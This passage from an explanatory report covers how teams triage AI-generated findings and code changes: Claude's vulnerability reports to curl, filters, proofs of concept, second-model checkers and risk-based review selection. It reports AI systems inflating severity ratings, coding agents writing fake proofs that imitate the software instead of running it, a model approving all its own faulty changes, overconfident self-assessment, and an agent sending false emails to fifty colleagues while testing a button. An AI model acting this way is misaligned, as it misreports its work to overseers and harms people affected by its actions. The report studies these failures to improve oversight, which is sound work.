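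His most important criticism concerns severity ratings. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If nine in ten reports are labeled high or critical, the label hardly helps a maintainer decide what to read first.

Anthropic replies that maintainers often apply severity rules specific to their project, which Claude does not have access to when it rates a bug. One maintainer may rate a bug critical when another would rate it low. Anthropic also publishes a comparison of Claude's ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings. The ratings match exactly in 88.0% of cases, and Anthropic says that the firms tend to rate lower because they take the project's context into account.

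In that comparison, however, the firms rated 75.5% of the findings high or critical, only slightly less than Claude's 76.6%. They differed mainly in how many findings they rated critical: 302 for Claude and 189 for the firms. If the firms already considered the context that leads maintainers to lower ratings, the gap would probably be larger. The samples differ, though, because Garrity could use only findings with a maintainer's rating.

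The 88% may also be too high because the comparison covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to critical and high findings when it reports. Findings that a firm had downgraded were therefore probably less likely to appear. In May, reviewers agreed that 69% of the valid findings Claude had rated high or critical belonged in that range. In the November comparison, the figure is 96%. Newer models may rate severity better, but selection could explain much of the increase.

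### Better reports and a longer queue at curl

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, is the best source on what it is like to receive these security reports. Curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the Internet, and he estimates that it has about thirty billion installations. During 2025, people sent the project so many worthless AI-written reports that it ended its bug bounty, which paid for reports of real flaws, on 1 February 2026. It also left HackerOne, the platform it had used to receive reports, but returned in March.

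By then, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, junk reports were no longer a problem, and 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. More of the others pointed to ordinary bugs. When a reader asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had stopped paying for reports only weeks earlier, so its experience alone cannot show whether the reports improved because of the tooling or the end of payments.

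In late May, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that curl was receiving more than one submission a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Earlier that month, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. The share confirmed as real vulnerabilities was roughly the same as in 2024, so curl had about four to five times as many real vulnerabilities to deal with and as many more reports that turned out not to describe one.

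A confirmed vulnerability also takes far more work than a rejected report. At the supplier-payment company, a reviewer who recognises a wrong correction rejects it and is finished. At curl, the team still has to write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the person who reported it. As a rough formula:

hours of work = reports × (hours to assess one + share confirmed × hours to repair one)

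Suppose that assessing a report takes one hour and dealing with a confirmed flaw takes another ten. If 5% of 100 reports are confirmed, the team needs 150 hours. If the volume doubles and the confirmed share triples to 15%, the team needs 500 hours. Each flaw fixed now takes about 17 hours instead of 30, but the total work has more than tripled. Even if the volume stayed at 100 reports, a 15% confirmed share would require 250 hours. Higher precision shortens a queue only if the time saved on false alarms exceeds the time added by handling more real flaws.

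Stenberg described spending almost all his days on security reports, on top of an already 50-hour week, and worried about his colleagues. Long AI-written texts added to the reading. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities waiting to be announced with the next release rose from 12 in late May to 18 in mid-June, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The number for the October release was 22, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

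Other maintainers report similar problems. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, calling the project's security mailing list almost unmanageable because different people find the same bugs with the same tools. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer who triages 20 to 40 reports a week says almost all are AI-written and that three to five duplicates are usual. He has raised his threshold for accepting a report after approving too many. Some recipients, including GitHub, now require a working demonstration of the attack.

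### When a real bug is not a vulnerability

Anthropic's findings in curl show how much the apparent quality of reports depends on what counts as a real finding. A first scan with Claude Mythos Preview, the main model in the programme, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the curl team accepted one (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three of the others were behaviours that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

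A larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities arrived on 5 November, after curl had joined Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as "just a bug" and found no bug in three. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability.

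These results are compatible with the 94% valid rate on Anthropic's dashboard, since a firm can confirm that a bug exists and the maintainer can still decide that it threatens nobody. Many of the 45 reports concerned situations that no user had ever encountered. The 11% also partly reflects a change at curl, which had started rejecting far-fetched cases that it would once have accepted as "low". Curl is also unusual because developers had already scanned it repeatedly with other AI tools, so the easy-to-find vulnerabilities were probably gone.

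The team still can't safely ignore such reports, because a single one can be worth more than an average precision figure reflects. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the same scanning service to find a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Curl rated its severity high, a level it had given to only two other vulnerabilities since 2021. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

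### Slowing the reports down

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic now aims to match its pace to what maintainers can absorb and to contact a project before sending it a large batch. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting are exempt. When the 45 reports reached curl in a single email, Stenberg filed them over several days to spare his team.

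The curl project also tried accepting no vulnerability reports for a month, July 2026, though customers with paid support kept their normal service. The maintainers rested, worked on neglected features and, according to Stenberg, had no emergency. He could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited, and he expected some reports to have piled up for August. By October the key maintainers were overloaded again.

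Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker instead of privately. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to help judge the reports and review the fixes. The total work stays the same, but more people can share it, and researchers can see what others have already reported. Attackers can read the reports too, so curl accepts this risk only for flaws below high severity, which account for more than 90% of submissions.

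Pacing reports has a similar drawback. A flaw that Anthropic holds back from an overloaded maintainer is still in the software, and other people with similar tools can find it. It waits on Anthropic's list instead of the maintainer's. The delay may not even help the maintainer much if other researchers report the same bug in the meantime.

Anthropic is also about to shorten its 90-day limit for publishing details of a flaw. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a patch is out. A maintainer who is making progress may get 14 more days. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to pass the finding to an outside coordinator and publish at the deadline. Shorter deadlines protect users when a maintainer could act faster, but they don't give an overloaded maintainer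 more time. To meet these deadlines while still pacing its reports, Anthropic would have to send the most dangerous flaws first and hold back the rest, which is hard because maintainers often lower the severity ratings. Its policy is generally to accept the maintainer's rating in a dispute, but the maintainer can rate a flaw only after reading the report.

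## Removing items before a person reads them

Curl's maintainers had to read 45 reports to find five vulnerabilities. An automatic filter could have removed some of the other 40 first, but like any filter, it might also have removed one of the five without anyone noticing. Teams usually start with the filters that need the least computation, so that the more demanding ones have fewer items to process.

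### Format checks and tests

Format and schema checks use almost no resources and reject items such as a bank account number of the wrong length, a record with a missing field or a code change that doesn't compile. The same input always gives the same result, so an engineer can trace a wrong rejection to a specific rule. At the supplier-payment company, the rule that no two suppliers may share an account would block a correct update if two subsidiaries of one group shared an account. The company would find out from an unpaid supplier or from staff who keep overriding the rule, so it should log overrides by rule.

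Static-analysis tools apply more elaborate rules, and they can raise false alarms. In 2015, Google engineers described Tricorder, the company's static-analysis platform, which let developers mark a warning as "not useful". The engineers counted a warning as an effective false positive if the developer did nothing about it, even if it was technically correct, and aimed to keep such warnings below 10%.

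Better rules can prevent many false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes changes to the rules of CodeQL, a widely used security analyser, that removed 409 of 500 false positives and kept seven of the eight true positives. With only eight true positives, the real loss rate could be close to zero or as high as half. Instructions that developers write to silence warnings can also go out of date. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) cites evidence that 50.8% of them no longer silence anything because the code has changed. Such an instruction could later hide a real flaw.

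Tests take more work, since someone has to write and maintain them, and they still let some wrong changes through. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) recounts a manual analysis of 251 patches by an early coding agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. Stricter tests catch more wrong changes, but they can also reject correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that when researchers strengthened the tests of a popular coding benchmark, 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed now failed. The researchers first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests required behaviour specific to one particular solution.

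*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined how often this happens to patches that agents submitted. The researchers loosened a single requirement in tests that looked too specific, then regraded patches that had failed. Between 64% and 72% of them passed, compared with 32% after a similar change on tasks whose tests had not looked too specific. Some of the patches that passed may still be wrong in ways the looser tests no longer detect.

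The same study suggests a way to spot an overly strict test. On the suspect tasks, 90% of failing patches passed every regression test (a test that existing behaviour still works), compared with 51% on the other tasks. If many separate attempts at a change pass the regression tests but fail the same new test, someone should read that test before asking the agent to try again.

### Reproducing the fault

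The most direct way to check a finding is to trigger the fault it describes. A program or input that does this is called a *proof of concept*. Writing one used to take an expert hours or days, but agents can now attempt it for a few dollars or less.

However, ordinary coding agents are poor judges of their own proofs. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial agents 96 false bug reports and asked them to write a proof or reject each report. One failed to reject 85% of them, and the other 96%. Some of their proofs were separate programs that imitated the software under test without running it. AnyPoC therefore has one agent check the report's factual claims, a second write and run the proof, and a third rerun it in a fresh environment without seeing the second agent's reasoning. With this arrangement, the same models rejected 85% and 96% of the false reports.

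AnyPoC also produced valid proofs for 61 or 62 of 96 real bugs, depending on the model. These results somewhat overstate its accuracy, because half of the false reports came from a pool that AnyPoC had already rejected. On reports filed by other users, it proved only 24 to 26 of 48 real bugs and rejected 40 to 47 of 48 false ones. In practice, three people used it to reduce about 2,700 candidate reports to 121 new bugs, of which developers have confirmed 108. Nobody knows how many of the other candidate reports described real bugs.

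A proof also makes it easier for the recipient to act. In *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) took 100 bug reports by Sashiko, Google's AI reviewer of kernel patches, and produced matching proofs for 49. Maintainers confirmed 34 of those 49 (69.4%), compared with 9.3% of Sashiko's text-only reports. The comparison exaggerates the effect of attaching a proof, since reports that can be proved are already more likely to be correct.

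A crash alone doesn't confirm a report either. A conventional testing tool in the same study crashed the kernel for 27 of the reports, but only nine crashes matched the reported fault. The team had to compare each crash with the report's claim.

The main danger is treating a failed reproduction as evidence that there is no bug. Wu and colleagues' system reproduced 64 of 100 known kernel bugs, so discarding every finding it could not reproduce would have lost the other 36. Many faults appear only with particular hardware, settings or timing. A team can notice such a loss when a user or another researcher later reports the same fault, but only if it keeps discarded findings and searches them whenever it confirms a new bug.

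Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, explain why dismissing a warning is harder than confirming it. One run that triggers the error proves the bug, but dismissing the warning requires showing that no possible run triggers it. In one of their examples, a kernel driver checks that a number is no larger than 16 before using it as a limit. An attacker can supply a huge negative number, which passes the check and then becomes 17 when the program converts it to a smaller format. Both an AI filter and human reviewers had missed this bug.

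In the tool EVIDENT, a language model selects and prepares the relevant code, but a conventional program analyser that covers all possible inputs decides whether to remove the warning. If the analyser can't rule out the error, the warning stays in the queue. On 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs, EVIDENT removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms and none of the bugs. Filters in which GPT-5.5 made the decision removed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. Because the test included only 40 bugs, the true share of bugs that EVIDENT removes could still be as high as about 7%.

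The filters that lost those bugs still had higher overall accuracy, by 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points, because they removed more false alarms. Accuracy is therefore a misleading way to choose a filter. If 10% of findings are real, a filter that discards everything is 90% accurate. A more useful measure for buyers is the share of real findings a filter keeps.

### Merging duplicates

Two reports are duplicates if one repair fixes both. Comparing where in the code each crash occurs takes little compute and finds some duplicates. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a system that does this first. Because one flaw can cause crashes in several places, the system then shows pairs of reports to three language models and merges a pair if at least two of them classify it as a duplicate.

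Merging too few reports wastes reviewers' time, as with the duplicates that Anthropic later removed from its ledger. Merging too many is worse because a real flaw gets lost in a report about another. Two different mistakes can crash the program on the same line, and fixing the first leaves the second in place. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Gabriel Nitu of the software company Splunk sets a stricter standard, requiring a duplicate to have the same root cause and affect the same operation. He also tracks reopened cases and wrong merges. Where merged reports came with proofs, the team can run every proof against the repaired program. Any proof that still works belongs to a different flaw or shows that the repair was incomplete.

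Repeated scans of the same code can produce many reports that are not duplicates. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark by a company that sells a competing scanner, nearly half of the vulnerability reports made only by language models appeared in just one of five identical scans. Each further scan can therefore add new reports to check, and some real flaws may appear only once.

### A second model as checker

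When tests and reproduction can't settle whether a claim is correct, a team can ask another model. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 findings, of which 10% are real, and the second model keeps 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones.

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| False | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The team now has 270 findings to review, at a precision of 33%. If it can review them all and its reviewers recognise every real flaw, it finds 90. Without the checker, 270 findings picked at random would contain about 27 real flaws. However, the checker has also discarded ten real flaws that nobody will see, and these are hard to find because they make up only 1.4% of the discarded findings. A later section covers how to estimate such losses by auditing rejected items.

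A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same two rates but its errors are independent, 81 real and 36 false findings remain, a precision of 69%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, all 270 findings remain.

The same problem arises between the checker and the generator. Many false findings occur because the generator misread the code, and a checker built on the same model may misread it in the same way and confirm the claim. If the checker kept 50% of the false findings instead of 20%, 540 would remain, and reviewers would find only 45 real flaws in their 270 reviews. A shared mistake does more harm with code changes, because the checker approves a faulty change instead of passing a false alarm to a person.

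Several studies have measured this overlap. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on maths, logic and knowledge questions. It defined a checker's gain as the share of correct answers among those the checker accepts, minus the share among all answers. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked those of a different model family. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a closely related model had produced it.

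Models from different families can make the same mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds more overlap among more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two models from different families had more similar errors than two models of different sizes from the same family. Since choosing models from different families doesn't guarantee different errors, the team has to run both models on items with known answers and count how often both get the same item wrong.

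The evidence is thinner for reviews of code and documents. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written files. Two reviews by the model that wrote the files found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song is the sole author, and he could not verify some of the records in his data.

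Ability also seems to explain much of the result in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a second model read each solution and returned a final version without running any code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
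| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts when it revised them but made Claude's worse, breaking 13 correct solutions and fixing three wrong ones. Claude working alone also beat every pair that started with a GPT-5.5 draft, and cost about half as much as the best of those pairs. A team that can afford the stronger model may get better results by having it write the code. The experiment probably overstates the damage a reviewer would do in practice, since most review tools comment on code without changing it.

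A checker that runs on the same model as the generator can still be useful if it has something the generator lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four such advantages: a narrower task, competing answers to compare, new evidence from looking up a source or repeating a calculation, and lessons from earlier failures. Asking a model to look again without any of these is less reliable. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old Python programs and then reviewed their own work. Overall, they caught about 68% of the unintended changes in behaviour, but one model approved all of its own. Its reviews sometimes explained correctly how division differs between the two versions of Python, yet still concluded that the program's behaviour had not changed.

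AI code reviewers also miss many things that people notice. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models detected 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised on 350 pull requests. Giving the models more of the surrounding code lowered their scores. Models get no credit for finding real faults that the human reviewers overlooked, and newer models may do better. In the Snyk benchmark, the model that found the most vulnerabilities on the reference list found 81% of them, but 41% of its reports were not on the list. The list came from Snyk's own scanner, so some of those reports may have been correct.

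A checker's error rates can also change when its prompt or the generator changes, even if the checking model stays the same. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more often. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that stronger generators make fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, so their remaining errors are harder for a checker to catch. A team should therefore measure its checker again whenever it changes the generator.

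### Making submitters supply the proof

An intake rule takes the recipient little effort because the submitter does the work. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other open-source infrastructure projects, asks people who scan its projects to test a proof of concept, compare the finding with the project's threat model and review everything personally before they send it. Its maintainers have received proofs that didn't compile and proofs that attacked a copy of the code instead of the real program. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* recommends that AI-assisted reports include the prompt, the model, the exact version of the code, the tools and the number of attempts. These details help a maintainer judge a report, but they don't show that the flaw is real.

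A submitter, or the submitter's agent, may also write a proof that succeeds only by its own definition of success. *NICE* (2026) addresses this with a fixed set of checks for what counts as a successful attack, so the proof's author can't invent a convenient definition. The recipient can then run the proof before anyone reads the report. *Antiproof* (2026) points out that Google already validates Linux kernel exploits automatically in its kernelCTF programme.

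Requiring a proof of exploit also turns away reports of real flaws. *Ulysses* (2026) sampled published security advisories and estimated that roughly half lacked such a proof. A person may understand a flaw without being able to exploit it, and CNCF notes that some models refuse to write exploits. CNCF therefore gives reports without a proof low priority instead of rejecting them. This is safer, provided that someone eventually reads them.

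Some projects filter by person instead. Pi, an open-source coding agent, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. This takes very little effort, but it rejects newcomers' good work along with their bad work, and newcomers who give up don't appear in the project's error figures. To notice the loss, maintainers would have to look for a fall in first-time contributors or for good fixes that people publish elsewhere.

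### Can automated review replace human review of routine changes?

If filters can remove bad items, they might also approve good ones. Meta and Spotify already merge some narrow kinds of change without a human decision. The case for doing so is strongest when a change is small, good tests cover the affected code and the team can undo it within minutes. An occasional mistake then does little harm, and people have more time to review riskier changes. At the company that Hao He and colleagues studied, the revert rate did not rise as AI reviews spread and human reviews became rarer.

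Supporters can also point out that the human review on offer is often not very careful. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes developers in her team at Google who faced a constant stream of small requests and began to click "Approve" by reflex. For colleagues in distant time zones, the team introduced approvals that take effect only if the tests pass, which removed 12-hour delays. Many agent-written changes get no visible review at all. In a sample of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review activity on 61%. (The 71% with review activity mentioned earlier comes from a different sample.)

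Opponents reply that a person must answer for whatever a team ships. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that machines can't carry responsibility, so people need to understand what the machines produce. He worries about developers who no longer know what is in their own codebase. If people only approve each morning what machines wrote and reviewed overnight, they are responsible for work they don't understand. One option he describes is to limit how much work comes in. He doesn't know what would make a continued rise in pace workable.

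Automated reviewers may also focus on the wrong things. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research finding that AI reviews of agent-written changes concentrate on style over deeper concerns. A change that looks routine can still do harm. Boonstra asked an agent, running without approval steps, to create a button. The agent clicked the button to test it and connected to an outdated email system, which sent false messages to fifty colleagues. She could have reverted the code in minutes, but she could not undo the emails.

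The two sides disagree mainly about whether someone has to read a change to be responsible for it. Ronacher allows that accountability might move upwards, to people who don't read each change, but says it isn't clear how. One way, suggested by Meta's runbooks, is for a named owner to answer for a whole class of changes, set its tests and limits, and lose the right to automatic merging if the class causes too many incidents. This seems reasonable for removing dead code, where tests and production monitoring expose most mistakes quickly. It works much less well for design changes, whose problems may appear only after a year of maintenance, and hardly at all for a supplier's new bank account, which no automated check can verify.

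## Choosing which items people review

Filters shorten the queue, but the supplier-payment company still has 2,000 corrections a day and time to review only 120. Reviewers who choose the right 120 catch nearly eight times as many errors as they would by choosing at random.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose for now that the company can hire as many reviewers as it likes. A review then pays for itself if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

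probability of error × detection rate × cost of an escaped error > cost of a review

The formula includes the detection rate because a review that misses the error prevents nothing. At the company, reviewers catch 80% of errors, an escaped error costs $2,000 and a review costs $15, so the break-even probability is 15 ÷ (0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.94%.

| Group | Share wrong | Loss prevented per review | Gain after the $15 cost |
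|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $800 | $785 |
| B | 10% | $160 | $145 |
| C | 2% | $32 | $17 |
| D | 0.8% | $12.80 | −$2.20 |

Groups A, B and C are worth reviewing. This would take 34 reviewers, correct 1,000 errors a day and gain the company $68,200 a day after costs. Reviewing group D as well would catch another 6.4 errors a day but reduce the gain by $2,200, so group D is not worth reviewing.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for data that software reads from financial documents. It also accounts for mistakes that reviewers introduce by assuming that a fixed share of fields is still wrong after review. If that share were 1% at the supplier-payment company, the break-even would rise to 1.75%, and the gain from reviewing a correction in group C would fall from $17 to $5. Small changes in the assumptions could therefore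 make group C not worth reviewing, while group A would be worth reviewing under almost any assumptions.

### When there is time for only 120 reviews

With limited capacity, the company should rank corrections by the loss that each minute of review is expected to prevent. As long as every review takes ten minutes, this gives the same order as ranking by probability of error. The reviewers open all 40 corrections in group A and 80 of the 160 in group B. They see 28 errors and catch about 22, compared with about three if they chose at random. The gain after costs is $43,000 a day, or 63% of what the company could gain with unlimited capacity, from 12% of the reviews. (In practice, some of the 120 places should go to random audits, which a later section covers.)

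One more review would go to another correction in group B and gain $145. This is the *shadow price* of review capacity, which is the value of one more review given how the company uses its capacity now. The average review currently gains more, $358, because the most valuable corrections already get reviewed. A manager who used the average to plan hiring would overestimate the value of a new reviewer by a factor of about 2.5.

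With the shadow price included, a review must prevent at least $160 of loss to be worth doing, which is $15 for its own cost and $145 for the review it displaces. This raises the minimum probability of error from 0.94% to 10%. Reviewing a correction in group C would still prevent more loss than it costs, but it would displace a review that prevents five times as much.

A fifth reviewer would add 30 reviews a day, all in group B, and earn the company $4,350 a day after review costs. A sixth would add the same amount. The seventh would finish group B after 20 reviews, move on to group C and add $3,070. Each full-time reviewer after the seventh would add only $510 a day. If training and management raised the true cost of a review from $15 to $33, reviewing group C would lose money. The company can therefore hire three more people with some confidence, but it should check its cost estimates before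 hiring an eighth reviewer.

The same calculation gives a dollar value for other uses of reviewers' time. An hour-long meeting for all four reviewers replaces 24 reviews in group B, which would have prevented about $3,800 in losses. Training that raised the detection rate from 80% to 85% would prevent another $2,800 in losses a day, about two thirds of the gain from a fifth reviewer.

### When some reviews take longer

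Suppose a correction in group A takes 20 minutes because the reviewer has to phone the supplier, while one in group C or D takes one minute because the reviewer changes only a postcode or a contact name.

| Group | Minutes per review | Loss prevented per review | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | $800 | $40 |
| B | 10 | $160 | $16 |
| C | 1 | $32 | $32 |
| D | 1 | $12.80 | $12.80 |

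The four reviewers have 1,200 minutes a day, and group A takes 800 of them. If they rank by probability of error, they spend the other 400 minutes on 40 corrections in group B and catch about 19 errors in total. If they rank by loss prevented per minute, they spend those 400 minutes on 400 corrections in group C, catch about 22 errors in total, and prevent $6,400 more in losses a day.

This result assumes that a one-minute review still catches 80% of errors. If it catches only 40%, reviewing group C prevents $16 of loss per minute, the same as reviewing group B. The company should therefore measure the detection rate of quick reviews separately, especially since reviewers may tire after hundreds of them.

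Some errors also cost more than others. A correction with a 1% chance of misdirecting $20,000 deserves the same priority as one with a 10% chance of misdirecting $2,000, if both take equally long to review and reviewers are equally good at catching the two errors.

### Where risk scores come from

All of these calculations need a probability of error for each item. One source is the confidence of the model that produced the item. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) compared several ways of turning these probabilities into one score for a code change, and the lowest token probability worked best. This makes sense because one wrong variable name can break a change even if every other token had a high probability.

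A team can also ask the model how confident it is, either overall or line by line, as in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025). If the team has access to the model's internal activity, it can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from that activity. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes on answers to financial questions, assuming reviewers could check 20% of the answers. For two models that tended to be overconfident, using the probe to choose answers for review caught 7.5 and 12 percentage points more of the errors than using the models' own estimates of how likely their answers were to be true.

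Another method is to run the model several times and count how often the answers agree. This takes several times as much computation, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

The score can also come from features of the item rather than from the model that wrote it. Meta scores the risk of code changes this way, whether people or AI wrote them. Adams and colleagues place this score in a line of research that predicts faults from a program's history of changes. Meta first used the score to decide which changes could go ahead during code freezes, when most changes have to wait. About 20 features of Meta's development tools now depend on it.

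Past human decisions may be the most useful source, because they show where the model has actually been wrong. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used them to check labels on cancer patients' records. A language model decided, at each change of drugs, whether the patient had started a new line of treatment. The system grouped similar decisions and estimated the chance of error in each group:

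estimated error = (decisions overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (decisions reviewed + 4)

The starting estimate counts as much as four reviews, so it matters less as real reviews accumulate. If it is 10% and clinicians have overturned three of six similar decisions, the estimated error is (0.4 + 3) ÷ (4 + 6), or 34%. Clinicians then review the patients whose decisions have the least support.

The researchers simulated this process on 136 patients whose records clinicians had already labelled. They measured how many patients had to be reviewed before unreviewed patients with an error made up only 5% of the group.

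| How the system chose patients | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |
| Past clinician decisions | 44.6% |
| The model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Random choice | 81.9% |

The method worked well partly because errors were concentrated in a few situations. Changes involving stem-cell transplants made up 8.7% of all changes but about 34% of the errors. The simulation assumed the clinicians were always right, and all its test groups came from the same 136 patients, so the savings could be quite different elsewhere.

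No score finds every error, so a team needs to review more items than it expects to be wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends that humans review a share of items equal to the model's error rate plus a buffer. At the supplier-payment company, matching the error rate would mean 60 reviews a day, but the 60 highest-scored corrections contain only 22 of the 60 errors.

### Why a score needs both calibration and ranking

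A risk score can be well calibrated and still rank badly, giving wrong items no higher scores than correct ones. At the company, 3% of corrections are wrong, so a score of 3% for every correction would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which to review.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found both problems when coding agents judged solutions to 100 programming tasks. On average, agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex gave the same model's solutions a 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. The agents scored a correct solution higher than a wrong one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

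Calibration was easier to fix than ranking. Platt scaling uses items with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. It reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success to about one percentage point, but normally leaves the order of the items unchanged. Asking the agents to look for bugs before giving a score also made them less overconfident, but did not improve the ranking for GPT-5.2-Codex. Newer models may be better at both calibration and ranking, so a team should test the model it uses.

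If a score is overconfident by the same factor for every item, the ranking doesn't change, but spending decisions go wrong. Suppose the company's model reports a third of the true risk for every correction. The reviewers still open the same 120 corrections, but group C's error rate appears to be 0.67%, which is below the break-even rate. The shadow price appears to be $38 instead of $145, so the company might decide not to hire reviewers who would save it many times what they cost.

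Overconfidence about one kind of item does more damage because it changes the order in which items are chosen for review. If the model scores the corrections in group A at a 5% risk of error instead of 50%, all 120 reviews go to group B. Reviewers then catch about 10 errors a day instead of 22, which costs the company another $25,600. They would not notice the problem, because they see only corrections from group B, which are wrong as often as their scores predict.

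This kind of overconfidence occurs in practice. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) describes a task in which a model labelled texts for empathy and was at least 90% confident in 78% of its labels. Only 38% of those labels were correct. On most of the study's other tasks, the confidence scores were still useful for ranking.

Who labels a classifier's training data can also affect how often it is confident when wrong. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. When people had labelled the training data, 2% to 14% of the classifiers' errors came with confidence above 90%. When language models had labelled it, the share was 11% to 30% for one model and 21% to 39% for another. Reviewers who check only low-confidence items would miss these errors.

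To check calibration, a team can group reviewed items by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that was wrong. It should do this separately for each important kind of item, since scores that are too high for one kind and too low for another can look well calibrated overall. The probability also has to refer to the unit that people review. An invoice with 20 fields, each with an independent 1% chance of error, has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

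### Reading a curve of errors against automation

A common way to present a risk score is a curve that shows how the error rate rises as more items skip review. The company's curve starts with the safest corrections:

| Corrections that skip review | Share of all corrections | Share of them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 0.8% |
| D and C | 90% | 1.3% |
| D, C and half of B | 94% | 1.7% |
| D, C and B | 98% | 2.0% |
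| All | 100% | 3.0% |

The last column shows the average error rate for everything that skips review, but the decision to automate more depends on the error rate of the items being added. Moving from 50% to 90% automation raises the average only from 0.8% to 1.3%, although 2% of the added corrections are wrong. Someone who compared the average with an acceptable rate of 1.5% would approve group C without noticing that its own error rate exceeds the limit.

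The column also leaves out errors that reviewers fail to catch. At 94% automation, 32 errors go unreviewed and reviewers miss about six more, so 1.9% of all corrections end up wrong. A curve drawn as if reviewers caught every error is too optimistic, particularly at low levels of automation, where people review more items.

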